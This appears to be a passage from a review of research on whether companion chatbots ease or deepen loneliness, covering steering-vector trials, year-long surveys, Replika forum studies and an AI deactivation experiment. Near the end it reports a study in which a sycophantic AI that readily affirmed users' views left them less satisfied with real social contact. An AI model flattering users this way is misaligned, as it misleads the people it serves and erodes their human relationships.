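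Few participants became attached enough to Replika to keep using it. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied had used it again, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Similarly, the sense of company that Social.AI's users felt faded within a week. In both studies, though, researchers had assigned the app to people who had not sought it out.

### Warmer chatbots and growing attachment

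A much larger trial varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model by adjusting its internal calculations directly. The coldest version was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own.

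People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment, however, increased over the month. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warmer versions, and it rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as coming to like the chatbot less while missing it more. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put some people off.

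This attachment brought no measurable social benefit. A combined score for loneliness and contact with other people differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the warmer and colder versions, and the data make a benefit of more than about 0.1 unlikely. This counts against the idea that chatbots compensate for a lack of companionship, at least in the general population, because a friendlier chatbot should then compensate better. The comparison doesn't show whether using a chatbot at all helps or harms, since everyone in it used one.

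People who used the warmer versions also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up suggests that many would not seek it.

### When a stranger works better

The best evidence for compensation comes from measurements taken soon after a conversation. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, in which AI companions eased loneliness as much as interacting with a person did. So Irena may feel less lonely when she closes the app.

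A trial with first-year students tested whether such relief builds up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a person and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than keeping the journal did, but it had not reduced their loneliness any more by the end of the trial.

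Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students need to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly face to face and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison was not entirely even. Students might also meet a human partner for lunch, which they could not do with Sam even if its memory improved.

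The result matters for displacement because it suggests that users may lose something when a chatbot takes the place of even a slight acquaintance. But students have many people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks companions might still help people who are more isolated, such as some elderly adults. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. This fits the compensation hypothesis, although it is only a correlation.

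The chatbot's purpose may matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't get the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish and explains that its AI coach leads users from talking about a feeling to doing something about it. Sam, by contrast, was instructed to listen and be supportive.

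### Which comes first, the chatbot or the loneliness?

A trial of a few weeks cannot detect changes that take months. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Dunn, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

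Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who used chatbots socially more than before tended to feel more isolated in the next survey, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict their later connection.

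A model with measurements in both directions can produce results like these. It consists of two equations, shown here for surveys in January and May:

Isolation in May = *a* + *b* × isolation in January + *c* × chat days in January

Chat days in May = *d* + *e* × chat days in January + *f* × isolation in January

Here *c* is the link from chatting to later isolation, and *f* is the link from isolation to later chatting. An example with four invented people shows how the model separates the two links. Isolation is scored from 1 to 7, and chat days are the number of days in a month when the person used a chatbot for company.

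| | Isolation, January | Chat days, January | Isolation, May | Chat days, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoife | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bruno | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Greta | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hamid | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Aoife and Bruno were equally isolated in January, but Bruno chatted on ten more days that month and was one point more isolated than Aoife in May. Greta and Hamid differ in the same way, so *c* is 0.1 points per chat day. Neither Aoife nor Greta chatted in January, but Greta was four points more isolated then and chatted on four more days in May. Bruno and Hamid show the same difference, so *f* is one day per point. In this example, chatting and isolation seem to influence each other. Because *c* and *f* have different units, researchers convert them to standard deviations before comparing their size.

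As in the ChatGPT trial, adjusting for starting scores doesn't rule out other causes, and knowing whether chatting or isolation came first doesn't either. Suppose Bruno's closest friend told him in December that she was moving abroad in March. He began chatting with a companion in January and felt isolated after she left. Because the chatting came first, his isolation would appear in the results as an effect of the chatbot, even though her departure caused it. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including relocations and breakups, but such a list could easily omit someone else's move.

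Adjusting for starting scores also only partly accounts for lasting differences between people, such as shyness. With three or more surveys, researchers can check whether Bruno was more isolated than his own average after periods when he chatted more than usual. This removes the effect of shyness that stays constant, but not the effect of a change such as a friend moving away.

If a week of heavy chatting made a user feel isolated for only a few days, surveys four months apart would probably miss it.

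Chatbot use predicted one measure of loneliness but not the other, which assessed people's general sense of social connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that this general sense is more stable and that she would not expect a chatbot to reshape it. A score that barely moves leaves little change to predict, so the non-significant result is weak evidence that chatbots don't affect social connection. However, the analyses were exploratory, and an effect that appears with only one of two measures needs to be replicated. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions, and he advised against calling them a spiral.

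The year-long study supports the compensation account's claim that lonely people turn to chatbots. It provides no evidence that the chatbots then relieve their loneliness, and answers to the single question hint that they increase it. Folk said the result would be consistent with people talking to an AI instead of a person, but researchers would have to measure time with people as well as loneliness to establish that.

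### Companion users with few people around them

Studies of people who chose to use a companion chatbot come closer to the users of greatest interest. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it, and people who gave that reason had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Overall, though, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing, so people's reasons for using the characters seem to matter more than how much they use them.

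The researchers also used the survey to test whether companion chatbots make up for having few friends. People with few friends tend to have lower wellbeing, and the researchers found no evidence that this disadvantage was smaller among those who used chatbots for company.

However, the number of people who count as "companion users" depends on how the term is defined. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51 per cent described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "partner". In a separate survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use all helped to explain it.

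Both surveys measured people only once, so low wellbeing may have come before chatbot use. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up Character.AI users after about a year. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The standardized associations are about −0.17 between engagement and in-person time and 0.14 between in-person time and wellbeing. Their product, −0.02, is the indirect association between engagement and wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people.

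The design can't show whether chatbot use displaces time with people or whether losing that time leads people to use chatbots more, because the researchers measured time with people only at the follow-up, together with current chatbot use. If Irena's friends move away and she then starts chatting more with the chatbot, she adds to the same correlation even though the chatbot didn't displace anyone. If the researchers had measured in-person contact in both surveys, they could have run the two equations above with contact in place of isolation.

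Engagement at the start of the year also had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end. The only link was indirect, through continued engagement, and it was tiny (−0.03 or weaker). Only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned, mostly because others had left the recruitment site. The researchers adjusted for known differences between those who stayed and those who left, but could not adjust for unknown ones.

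### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a team led by Aalto University in Finland (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Reddit posts instead of using questionnaires. They collected posts by Replika users from the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with similar people who posted about general chatbots, about voice assistants, or about no AI at all.

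They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users to remove any trend that affected everyone on Reddit. For example, if signs of loneliness rose from 4 to 7 posts per hundred among Replika users and from 4 to 5 among similar people (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be 3 − 1, or 2 posts per hundred.

The results were mixed. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than that of the comparison groups. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says the study included nearly 2,000 users and was one of the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject.

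"Causal" is too strong a word for these findings. The team interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to the chatbot during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A breakup in March could lead someone both to join a Replika forum in April and to write sadder posts all summer. Matching people on posts they wrote before the breakup can't correct for its effects. People can also start using Replika before they first post on the forum, so the "before" year may already include months of chatting. And discussing AI partners on a forum encourages people to write about feelings they previously kept to themselves.

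Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, believes that unconditional support from an AI makes human relationships seem more demanding, until people stop reaching out to others. The Reddit data don't show people withdrawing, since users' posts focused more on their relationships over time. But an experiment supports the first half of her explanation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that after three weeks of talking with an AI that readily affirmed their views, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They had also become nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. Displacement may therefore begin with a change in what people expect of one another, before they spend less time together.

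### Two weeks without AI

The most direct way to test whether AI displaces human contact is to take the AI away and see whether people socialize more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

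People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18. The loneliness gap persisted, at 0.16, two weeks after they could use AI again. An effect of 0.10 is small. If you picked one person from each of two otherwise identical groups, the one who had given up AI would be less lonely about 53 per cent of the time. A difference of that size would almost certainly have gone undetected in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, so the two results don't conflict. The result also fits the French experiment, in which daily AI conversations made people lonelier.

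Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. But that expectation would probably also have led them to report feeling happier, and neither their emotional state nor their general wellbeing changed significantly. Dropout is a bigger worry, because 86 per cent of the two-week group finished, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. This may be because the two-week group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the difference in dropout.

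Eighty-four per cent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not companionship, and the effect did not depend on how much time they normally spent on it each day. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. But only 7.7 per cent of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives. Others credited more free time and fewer distractions, which might come from giving up any absorbing app.

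If practical help from a chatbot can replace conversations with people, a chatbot can make someone lonelier even if it doesn't feel like company. None of these studies tested a chat with several agents, but the point applies to those chats too. An employee who learns about parking permits from an HR chatbot with several hidden agents no longer has a reason to ask a colleague. A chat with agents acting as a mechanic, a budget adviser and a friend covers more of the questions people ask each other, so it might replace more conversations than a single companion would, even if users never grow attached to any of the agents.
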